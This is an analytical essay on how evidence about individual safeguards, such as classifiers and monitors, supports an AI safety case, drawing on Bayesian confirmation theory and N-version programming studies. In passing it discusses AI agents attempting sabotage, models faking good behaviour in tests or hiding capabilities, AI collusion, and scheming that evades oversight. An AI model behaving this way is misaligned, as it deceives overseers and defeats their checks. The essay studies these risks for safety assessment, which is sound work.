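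Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, also wants to do without starting beliefs, which he says give nobody else a reason to accept the verdict. He compares only how probable the result is under each combination of hypothesis and auxiliary assumption. In his example, a man tests positive for tuberculosis, but nobody knows which of two test kits was used. With one kit, a positive result is about 500 times as probable if he has the disease as if he doesn't; with the other, it is 198 times. The result is therefore strong evidence of tuberculosis whichever kit was used, but very weak evidence about the kit, and even which kit it favours depends on whether he is ill. This refutes the strict claim that evidence must always affect a hypothesis and its auxiliary assumptions alike.

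Sober's method helps less when all we know is that the chatbot failed. If K is true, the failure rules out S, and if K is false, the failure is no evidence about S. The same is true with S and K exchanged, so the likelihoods alone don't favour either explanation. His example also relies on each kit having known error rates, but "the classifier doesn't work" could mean that it misses 2% of attacks or 90%, which would give very different probabilities of a failed test.

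### What a pass shows

Dorling also ran the moon calculation as if the observation had agreed with the prediction, as people believed it did until Adams found the mistake. Confidence in Newton's theory rises from 0.9 to 0.996, and confidence in the auxiliary assumption rises from 0.6 to 0.964. Both rise a lot because the observation would have had a probability of at most one in 20 if either were false.

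Safety tests seldom have this advantage. Consider an idealized end-to-end test in which testers try to get usable weapon instructions from the chatbot with every safeguard on. The chatbot passes if at least one route holds and fails otherwise. The chance of a pass is 0.908 before the test, and it would still be 0.8 if the assessor knew that the classifier was useless, because the model may not know anything dangerous. A pass therefore raises confidence in S only from 0.6 to about 0.65. It raises confidence in A from 0.8 to about 0.88, although the testers never examined the model's knowledge separately.

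The 0.65 is a weighted average over two situations. If the model lacks the capability, the test was bound to pass, and confidence in the classifier should stay at 0.6. If the model has the capability, only route B could have produced the pass, so S and K must both be true. After a pass, these situations have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the average is 0.88 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 1, or about 0.65.

The same pass would make the assessor certain of C, because we assumed that a chatbot can't pass without a sound route. In real tests, a chatbot sometimes passes because the testers weren't good enough. Suppose a chatbot with no sound route would still pass 30% of the time. A pass then raises confidence in C to 0.97. The new classifier tests in the running example had almost exactly the same effect on C by raising S to 0.95, so for this model the two kinds of test deserve the same credit.

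They begin to differ when the company releases a more capable model with the same classifier. The last column of the table gives confidence in C if the new model is known to have the capability, which leaves only route B.

| Evidence | S | K | A | C now | C with a capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Good tests of the classifier alone | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
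| End-to-end pass that either route could explain | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Pass that only route B could explain | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

A company that relied on the end-to-end pass would find that most of its evidence had disappeared with the old model.

The last row describes a test that checks the classifier and its auxiliary assumptions together but keeps the model's ignorance from affecting the result. It assumes that the test would pass 20% of the time even if S or K were false. Testers could run such a test by counting any attempt to answer a dangerous request as a failure, even if the answer is nonsense. But the model may have learned to refuse such requests itself, which could also explain a pass. The testers could avoid this by putting the classifier in front of a different model that answers everything, but they would then need another auxiliary assumption,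 that the classifier performs equally well with the real model.

A pass can also be too good to support the theory being tested. Dorling imagines a test of extrasensory perception in which the subject guesses a thousand playing cards correctly. Even believers think the ability is delicate and unreliable, so a perfect score would suggest cheating and count against their claim. More often, he says, a suspiciously perfect result casts doubt only on itself and leaves the theory's credibility unchanged.

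Suppose the chatbot's testers expect a working classifier to block 98% of their 1,000 requests, and the results show all 1,000 as blocked. If the outcomes were independent, a working classifier would have less than a two-in-a-billion chance of producing this result. A fault that makes the scoring program mark everything as blocked would be a much better explanation, even if the prior probability of that fault were only one in 10,000. The fault would give a perfect score to any classifier, good or bad, so confidence in S should hardly change until someone has checked the program.

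### Switching off one layer at a time

The simplest way to find out what produced an end-to-end pass is to repeat the test with the classifier off. If the testers now get usable instructions, the model has the capability, and in the idealized case all the credit for the earlier pass goes to the classifier and its auxiliary assumptions. If they still get nothing usable, the model's lack of capability explains both results, and the earlier pass is not evidence about the classifier. Mayo describes the same kind of argument about telescopes, where astronomers can attribute an anomaly to a distortion if the anomaly disappears when the distortion is absent.

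The method also works for several safeguards. The company starts with every safeguard on, switches one off, counts how many more attacks succeed, then switches it back on before testing the next. Each count measures what that safeguard adds to the others. The counts don't always add up to what the safeguards achieve together, because safeguards can overlap or depend on each other.

The table gives invented results for two companies that each send 1,000 attacks to a capable model. The first company's classifier and monitor catch mostly the same attacks. The second company's monitor needs the classifier's scores to work.

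| Layers switched on | Successful attacks, first company | Successful attacks, second company |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier only | 100 | 600 |
| Monitor only | 120 | 1,000 |
| Both | 90 | 100 |

At the first company, switching off the classifier lets through 30 more attacks and switching off the monitor lets through 10 more. Adding these increases credits the layers with stopping 40 attacks, when together they stop 910. At the second company, the increases are 900 and 500, which add up to 1,400, although the two layers together stop only 900 attacks. Each count is correct, but the sum counts 500 attacks twice because stopping them takes both layers.

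Running all four combinations reveals the interaction. If the company wants to divide the total, it can average what each layer adds when it comes first and when it comes second, an average economists call the Shapley value. The first company's classifier then gets credit for 465 attacks and its monitor for 445, which add up to 910. These figures suit a report on each layer's contribution, but they are a poor guide to the effect of removing one, because switching off the monitor today would let through only 10 more attacks.

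Testing every combination of layers soon takes many runs. With ten layers, testing the full system and then removing each layer in turn takes 11 runs. Removing every pair as well brings the total to 56, and testing every combination takes 1,024. A company can save effort by starting with the pairs most likely to interact, such as safeguards that share a base model or use each other's output.

The attacks may also change when a layer is off. Testers who know there is no classifier won't bother to disguise their requests, which could make the requests easier for the monitor to catch and so make it look better than it is. Sending identical requests in every run avoids this, but then the testers can't exploit the gap that the missing layer leaves. The company needs runs with identical requests to compare the layers fairly. It also needs a separate run in which testers can adapt, to find out how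 much damage losing a layer would do.

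## Whether support for a safeguard carries up to the safety conclusion

The credit of 0.063 for the new classifier tests relied on the inference that the tests support C because they support S and S supports C. This inference is often right, but probability theory doesn't guarantee it, and it fails for some of the most natural evidence that a safeguard works.

### When support passes along a chain

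One claim supports another if learning the first raises the probability of the second. Roche uses a pack of cards in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* to show that support is not transitive, meaning that it doesn't always pass along a chain. Learning that a card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1, and learning that a card is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that a card is a heart reduces the probability that it is a diamond to zero. Roche and Shogenji give a more familiar example in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*. Academic philosophers are more likely than other people to have doctorates, and people with doctorates are more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that academic philosophers are more likely to be well paid.

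In both cases, the evidence affects the last claim by a path that bypasses the middle one. Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that support does pass along if no such path exists. The middle claim then "screens off" the evidence, which means that once an assessor knows whether the middle claim is true, the evidence makes no further difference to the last one. (Eells and Sober had proved the same result for probabilistic causes in 1983, as Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, point out.)

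Let E be the evidence. Screening off requires that P(C | S and E) = P(C | S) and that P(C | not S and E) = P(C | not S). The proof splits C into the cases where S is true and where it is false, with and without the evidence:

P(C | E) = P(C | S) × P(S | E) + P(C | not S) × (1 − P(S | E))

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × (1 − P(S))

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

P(C | E) − P(C) = [P(C | S) − P(C | not S)] × [P(S | E) − P(S)]

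The first bracket is positive if S supports C, and the second is positive if E supports S. If both conditions hold, E supports C. For the chatbot, the brackets are 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 and 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and their product is again 0.063. The 0.18 is the classifier's Birnbaum importance, so an assessor who multiplies that importance by the change in the probability of S relies on screening off.

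Roche shows that a weaker condition is enough. The evidence may affect C directly, as long as it never lowers the probability of C once the assessor knows whether S is true. In an earlier example from Shogenji, the Dalai Lama testifies in Hindi that he lives in India. Living in India makes him more likely to speak Hindi, and his use of Hindi is further evidence that he does. A classifier test could help in the same way if its logs also contained evidence that the model had little knowledge of weapons.

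Unlike evidence from live use, an isolated test of the classifier on the testers' own requests nearly meets the screening-off condition, because the model never answers and the assessor learns nothing about what information it could provide.

### The monitor that catches something

Suppose the company replaces the classifier with a monitor that reads the chatbot's answers and stops dangerous ones before the user sees them. The starting figures are the same, with S now meaning that the monitor works. In the first month, the monitor stops dozens of answers that appear to contain weapon instructions. This is good evidence for S, and the assessor raises confidence in S to 0.95. But a model that lacked the capability couldn't have written accurate instructions, so the catches are also evidence against A.

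The same thing can happen when a developer argues that an AI agent is safe partly because it is trustworthy. If a monitor catches the agent trying to sabotage its work, the developer has learned that the monitor can catch sabotage and that the agent attempts it.

How far confidence in A should fall depends on what the answers contained. It may hardly fall if experts find that the answers were mostly nonsense, but it should fall almost to zero if the instructions in them would have worked. The table keeps K at 0.9 and still treats the premises as independent after the catches.

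| Confidence in A after the catches | Confidence in C | Change from 0.908 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.971 | +0.063 |
| 0.60 | 0.942 | +0.034 |
| 0.37 | 0.909 | about 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.884 | −0.024 |
| 0 | 0.855 | −0.053 |

If confidence in A falls below about 0.37, C has less support than it had before the monitor caught anything. Confidence in A falls that far if the catches are more than about seven times as likely from a model that has the capability as from one that lacks it.

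At 0.20, the gain that reaches C through S is still 0.063, but the direct effect of losing confidence in A is −0.087. Roche's condition fails here because even an assessor who already knew that the monitor worked would lower confidence in C from 0.98 to 0.92. The condition also fails at 0.60, although confidence in C rises. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for support to pass upward. When it fails, the assessor has to do the full calculation.

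The credit for this evidence is negative, but the monitor has become more valuable. With A at 0.20, removing the monitor would lower confidence in C from 0.884 to 0.20, a loss of 0.684, compared with 0.108 before the catches. The company should keep the monitor and stop relying on the inability argument. It should not prefer the month in which nobody looked at the logs, because the model was just as capable then.

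The problem remains even with fixed credits. An engineer who credits the monitor with a tenfold reduction in risk can keep that figure after the monitor catches dangerous outputs, but must raise the estimate of how often the chatbot produces them. Otherwise the safety case will include the monitor's success but not the higher rate of dangerous outputs behind it.

### Getting over a threshold

Release decisions usually depend on whether confidence is high enough, not just on whether it has risen. Roche and Shogenji show that screening off doesn't guarantee enough confidence in C. Evidence can raise confidence in S above a threshold, and knowing that S is true would raise confidence in C above it, yet the evidence can still leave confidence in C below the threshold.

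Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the assessor has only 0.2 confidence in A. The isolated classifier tests raise confidence in S from 0.6 to 0.95, which is over the threshold, but confidence in C is then only 0.884. If the assessor were certain of S, confidence in C would be 0.92. The small remaining doubt about S therefore keeps C below the threshold, although nothing has gone wrong with the tests.

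It is safer to reason from a whole route than from a single premise. By the Fréchet bounds, C is at least as probable as route B, so if evidence raises the probability of the whole of route B above the threshold, the probability of C must be above it too, whatever happens to route A.

Evidence can support a safeguard and still lower confidence in C. Roche and Shogenji illustrate this with a visitor to a zoo who sees what looks like a zebra. The sighting supports the claim that the animal is a zebra, which entails that it isn't a mule disguised as one. But a disguised mule would look the same, so the sighting also makes it more likely that the animal is a disguised mule.

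Good behaviour in testing can raise both the chance that an AI system is trustworthy and the chance that it is faking. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 60% chance of being trustworthy, a 30% chance of misbehaving openly, and a 10% chance of faking good behaviour. The model behaves perfectly in testing, which rules out open misbehaviour. The chance that it is trustworthy rises to 86%, and the chance that it is faking rises to 14%. A safeguard designed to catch faking is therefore more important after the test than before it.

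### A second argument that makes things worse

The monitor's catches were evidence against route A, so it isn't very surprising that they could lower confidence in C. Littlewood and Wright found a more surprising case, in which two arguments both succeed and each raises confidence on its own, but adding the second lowers the confidence gained from the first.

Their model takes up Bloomfield and Littlewood's pairing of a testing leg with a proof leg, here called verification, for the claim that some software fails less than once in a thousand demands. It has six variables:

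| Variable | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether the specification is correct | Nothing else in the model |
| The software's true failure rate | The specification |
| Whether the oracle, which judges the test outputs, is correct | The specification |
| Whether testing finds any failures | The failure rate and the oracle |
| Whether verification succeeds | The failure rate and the specification |
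| Whether the assessor accepts the claim | The results of testing and verification |

The testing and verification legs both depend on the specification. If it is wrong, the software is probably worse, the oracle may also be wrong, and verification compares the program with the wrong standard. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that any program passes verification against a wrong specification and that any program passes testing with a wrong oracle. The assessor starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities after 4,602 tests without a failure and a successful verification.

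In their most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045, so adding the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.014.

The example is less encouraging than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe the specification and the oracle as tending to be right or wrong together, but their figures imply that the oracle is more likely to be correct when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is correct (38%). That is odd, because testers derive the oracle from the specification. If the association were equally strong in the expected direction, their formula would give a combined doubt of about 0.09.

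In another of their examples, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being correct. Verification wrongly rejects one perfect program in ten and wrongly passes one imperfect program in ten. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. The table applies their formula to different degrees of association.

| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after testing | Doubt after testing and verification |
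|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 0.066 | 0.032 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 70% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 100% | 0.088 | 0.104 |

Above about 70%, the successful verification weakens the safety case. In this example, only about half of all programs would pass against a correct specification, but every program passes against a wrong one, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 20% to 33%. If the specification is wrong, testing would probably have exposed a bad program as long as the oracle was right, but neither leg offers any protection if the oracle was wrong too.

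Littlewood and Wright's most striking case came from a computer search for such reversals. Confidence in the claim starts at 0.800. Verification alone would raise it to 0.966, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 0.9996. With both, confidence is 0.967, so adding the verification to the tests multiplies the doubt by almost 90.

They attribute this to the long run without failures, which makes the assessor slightly more suspicious of the oracle, and so of the specification. But that shift is tiny, and in their figures the verification causes a much larger one. The assessor is almost certain that the specification is correct, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that the program is perfect. Since an imperfect program almost never passes verification against a correct specification, a pass is nearly 120 times as likely if the specification is wrong. Adding the verification therefore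 raises doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%, and in nearly all of those cases the oracle is wrong too. Doubt of 3.7% is an improvement for an assessor who started with 20% doubt about the software, but not for one whose tests had already reduced it to 0.04%.

Littlewood and Wright say that some of these starting beliefs seem unrealistic, and they don't know whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. They suspect that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate it. But the effect would still occur in the striking case under a milder assumption. If a wrong specification let through only one program in ten, confidence from the two legs together would be about 0.997, still below the 0.9996 from testing alone. And the 70% in the simpler example isn't extreme for an oracle that testers copied from the specification. Littlewood and Wright never found the reverse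 effect, in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowers confidence, and they conjecture that it can't occur in their model.

For the chatbot, the threat model could serve as the specification. Suppose the company uses one list of dangerous tasks to test both what the model knows and what the classifier blocks. If a weak chatbot fails every task and a hastily built classifier blocks every request, an assessor might reasonably start to doubt the list.

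### Whether varied evidence is better

A natural remedy is to collect more varied evidence. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than similar evidence does, other things being equal. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann found exceptions using a model in which an instrument is either fully reliable or gives positive reports at random.

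Suppose an assessor has 0.5 confidence that a classifier works and asks a laboratory to test it. The assessor thinks the laboratory has a 20% chance of being competent, and that an incompetent one would approve classifiers at random 10% of the time. One approval raises confidence to 0.78. A second approval from the same laboratory raises it to 0.96, while one from a different, equally doubtful laboratory raises it to only 0.92. An incompetent laboratory would seldom approve twice, so the repeat is good evidence that this one is competent. In general, a second positive report raises confidence more when it comes from the same source than from a different, equally doubtful one if the chance that a source is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable source reports negatively, is more than one half.

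Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as if they gave random results. An incompetent laboratory is more likely to have a systematic bias, such as a scoring program that always makes the same mistake. If so, the repeat approval leaves confidence at 0.78, and the second laboratory is better. This seems more realistic for automated safety tests, which often run the same code each time. But Claveau found that the thesis could still fail when sources were only partly independent, though only if they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

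That restriction didn't hold up. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, let a source report on different signs of the hypothesis. In one example, the source is 75% likely to be reliable, and each sign appears 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A positive report on one sign raises confidence in the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. A positive report from the same source on a second sign lowers it to 0.67, whereas a repeat of the first report would leave it at 0.79. Confidence falls because a biased source is more likely to report both uncommon signs than the signs are to appear together. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second.

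Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In 28% of the cases their model allows, testing different signs with a single source was worse than testing the same sign again. It was never worse if each sign was at least as likely to appear when the hypothesis was true as to be absent when it was false. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes compare these results with their own model and find that the value of agreeing evidence depends on how one models an unreliable source. A safety team should therefore find out how its tests are likely to go wrong before it decides whether to repeat one or commission a different one.

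Bovens and Hartmann also found that a better reason to trust an instrument can make its results less valuable. Suppose an assessor has 0.5 confidence in a hypothesis and 0.45 confidence that a test is reliable, and that an unreliable test gives a positive result 40% of the time. A positive result raises confidence in the hypothesis to 0.75. Now suppose a new theory raises confidence in the test to 0.5, but implies that the test is 80% likely to be reliable if the hypothesis is true and 20% likely if it is false. The same result now raises confidence in the hypothesis to only 0.73, because a false positive has become more likely. Inability tests have this weakness if a capable model might hide its capability, because they are then less reliable for capable models than for models that lack the capability.

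### Finding the other premises

An assessor can check for screening off by asking whether the evidence would still change their confidence in C if they already knew for certain that the safeguard worked, and whether it would if they knew that it didn't. If the answer is no both times, they can multiply the change in S by the safeguard's Birnbaum importance to get the change in C. Otherwise, they also need to find the other premises that the evidence affects and re-estimate them.

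| Evidence | S: the safeguard works | A: the model lacks the capability | Confidence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It blocks the testers' requests in an isolated test | Rises | No change | Rises |
| It catches accurate instructions in live use | Rises | Falls | Could go either way |
| It raises no alerts in a month of live use | Falls, if anything | Rises | Could go either way |
| Testers get past it and receive nonsense | Falls | Rises | Could go either way |
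| Testers get past it and receive accurate instructions | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Evidence against a safeguard can therefore strengthen the safety case. Suppose testers get past the classifier so often that confidence in S falls to 0.2, but the chatbot's answers are useless every time. Confidence in C will still rise if confidence in A goes above about 0.89.

The table leaves out K, which can change the answer. Each catch in live use shows that at least some dangerous answers reach the monitor. If the catches raised confidence in K from 0.9 to about 0.96, confidence in C would be no lower than at the start, even if they also reduced confidence in A to zero. A few catches on the website wouldn't justify that large an increase in K, because they don't show whether the monitor also covers the mobile app.

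The company can separate these effects by inserting dangerous answers, written by experts, into the output of every service and counting how many the monitor stops. The result would bear on S and K but not on A, because the chatbot didn't write the answers. If it raised confidence in S to 0.95 and in K to 0.97, confidence in C would be at least 0.92, even if the real catches had refuted the inability argument.

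## Whether the routes are independent

Almost every figure for the chatbot so far comes from multiplying the doubt about route A by the doubt about route B, which is correct only if the routes are independent. Engineers have studied independence since the 1980s by running separately written programs on the same inputs, and researchers have recently done the same with language models. Routes in a safety case are harder to study, because a company argues about one model and can't repeat the argument a million times.

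### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Much of the early work concerned N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, three ordinary programs can make a very reliable system. In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee that the versions will fail independently.

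Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. If two teams never communicate, their programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. A variance is never negative, so multiplying the failure rates gives too low a figure unless every input is equally hard.

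Suppose two programs never fail on half the inputs and each fail 20% of the time on the other half. Each program fails on 10% of inputs overall, so multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 0.01. But on the hard half, both programs fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the true joint rate is 0.02. The extra 0.01 is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 10% to 20%.

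Ghanem (2026), in the preprint *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the same reasoning to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. (A preprint is a paper that its authors release before peer review.) If b(x) and t(x) are the probabilities that the writer and the checker fail on x, the formula becomes

P(both fail) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both the writer and the checker. Ghanem argues that sharing a base model or training data makes this more likely, because the checker will tend to miss the mistakes that the writer tends to make.

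The formula can also describe arguments if x is the AI model being assessed instead of an input. Some models are probably hard to assess by any method, perhaps because they work in a field that few testers understand. If half of all models are hard to assess, and two arguments are each wrong about 20% of those models and none of the others, both arguments will be wrong about 2% of all models, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

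### Doing better than independence

Covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller showed that if teams deliberately use different methods, the methods can in principle fail together less often than they would under independence, because the inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Suppose the inputs are split into two equal halves, and one method fails on 15% of the first half and 5% of the second, while the other does the reverse. Each method fails on 10% of all inputs, but they fail together on only 0.75%, compared with 1% under independence.

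The chatbot's routes could have this relationship if the company checked its traffic more carefully whenever it suspected that the model was dangerous. Suppose confidence in K, the classifier's auxiliary assumptions, is 0.98 if the model has the capability and 0.88 if it lacks it. The average is still 0.9. After the tests, doubt about C would be 0.2 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98), or about 0.014, which is about half the 0.029 under independence. The doubt is lower because the company needs the classifier only if the model has the capability, and that is when it has checked the classifier's auxiliary assumptions most thoroughly.

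Using a different method may only make the covariance less positive, though that is still an improvement. To claim that the covariance is negative, a developer would have to show that each method is strong where the other is weak.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran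 all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas their individual failure rates would imply about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them too. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures for that pair would be less than one.

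Knight and Leveson found that about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

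Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. As quoted there, the critics complained of a "casual programming process", too little testing and a program too small to allow much diversity. They also said that in their own experiment at UCLA, the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs included only one identical pair.

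Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested independence. They add that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms in detail, which would have made the UCLA programs less diverse than their own. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities later reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, and John Kelly, one of their critics, was on the study team.

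The reply comes from one side of the dispute, but the NASA study makes it hard to dismiss the original result as a product of careless student work. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also concluded from the faults in the 27 programs that minor changes to how programmers work would do little to prevent correlated failures. The critics have a stronger case about scope, since Knight and Leveson tested one small problem and acknowledge that the result may not extend to others. They also did not claim that N-version programming is useless. On average, three of their programs voting together failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 702 times for a single program. But independence would have reduced this to about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overstated the system's reliability.

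### Programs written by language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in a June 2026 preprint, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the agents the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table compares the two experiments. The expected figures for voting and the expected joint failures for the students are calculated from the published results.

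| Result over a million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |
| Same, if independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |

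Voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students', although the agents' programs were better individually. This suggests that the agents' programs were further from independence. Joint failures suggest the opposite, since the agents had fewer than four times the number expected under independence, compared with ten times for the students. That comparison is misleading because it counts an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which 18 do. It also depends heavily on one poor program, which failed 10,469 times and accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected joint failures.

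Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. The specification asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the matching pairs were written in different languages or by agents from different companies.

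Ron and colleagues are nonetheless enthusiastic about voting. They point out that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs had no failures. But 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two programs that never failed and could outvote any third. Only 1,548 of the other 7,000 possible groups had no failures, so most of the failure-free results came from the quality of the programs rather than from diversity.

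*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, a July 2026 preprint by Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, reports tests of twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. This is a broader basis for conclusions about language models than one specification. For each problem, each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five languages and three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed a basic check. For each problem, they then ran the remaining solutions on ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

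For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two solutions each fail 5 of 20 tests, for example, chance gives 5 × 5 / 20 = 1.25 shared failures. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts, as did 71.8% on edge cases. This method treats all tests within each group as equally hard, so some of the excess is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described, and the rest may come from habits the models share. The study can't separate the two, but a developer estimating how often two safeguards will fail together needs to count both.

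Voting among five solutions raised the average share of problems solved from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independence would have allowed. Voting among five solutions from one model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Even the best pair of models solved a slightly smaller share of problems together (0.97) than the strongest model alone (0.98).

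Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 partly correct solutions to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 solutions failed 16 different sets of tests, but most made the same mistake, relying on overall totals when the answer depended on the layout of a grid. A company that looked only at which tests each solution failed could underestimate how much the solutions had in common.

It is less clear whether better models will be more independent. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, apparently because they avoided simple errors. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found the opposite trend on a different measure, where models agreed more on their mistakes as they became more capable. The two findings may be compatible, because a strong model can avoid a weak model's mistakes while sharing those of other strong models. Nogueira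 and colleagues didn't test the largest frontier models, so their study doesn't show whether the trend holds for those models.

These experiments give a developer reason to expect that two safeguards built on one base model will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and that using different models will reduce joint failures without making the safeguards fully independent. However, none of the experiments tested a classifier and a monitor for a chatbot.

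### Overlap among alignment techniques

A developer might also rely on several training techniques to make a model trustworthy. In the preprint *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether such techniques would fail under the same conditions. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent, but a one in ten chance if their failures are perfectly correlated.

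They compared seven techniques against seven possible problems:

- Developers won't accept the cost of using the technique.
- AI capabilities grow very far or very suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalize from safety training in dangerous ways.

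For each combination, they used the literature and their own reasoning to judge whether the problem could defeat the technique. The table shows counts of the answers in their summary grid.

| Technique | How it works | Problems that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another AI rates them | 6 | 0 |
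| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust the model's internal activity | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | 2 | 0 |

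The first three techniques share five problems, so Dung and Mai warn against relying on them alone. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalization is the only problem that clearly applies to both. The last two techniques have few problems, but one is that commercial developers may refuse to pay for them.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of their judgements are inconsistent. For example, they rate iterated amplification in their grid as having no problem with faked good behaviour or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

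Even an accurate grid wouldn't measure correlation, because it doesn't include the probability of each problem. Suppose two techniques each fail 10% of the time and share one problem that always defeats both. If that problem occurs 1% of the time and their other failures are unrelated, they fail together about 1.8% of the time. If it occurs 9% of the time, they fail together about 9% of the time. The grid would look the same in both cases. It also wouldn't show correlations between different problems. A sudden jump in capabilities might make faked good behaviour more likely, so two techniques could fail together without sharing any problem in the grid. The grid is best used as a list of possible common causes to investigate.

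### An inability argument that assumed oversight

Two routes can also share a premise that nobody has written down. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found an example in a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They discuss it in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, a preprint from August 2026. Google DeepMind presented the case as an inability argument, claiming that scheming by the model couldn't cause severe harm in Google's internal use. The argument relied on tests of whether the model was stealthy enough and understood its situation well enough to cause such harm.

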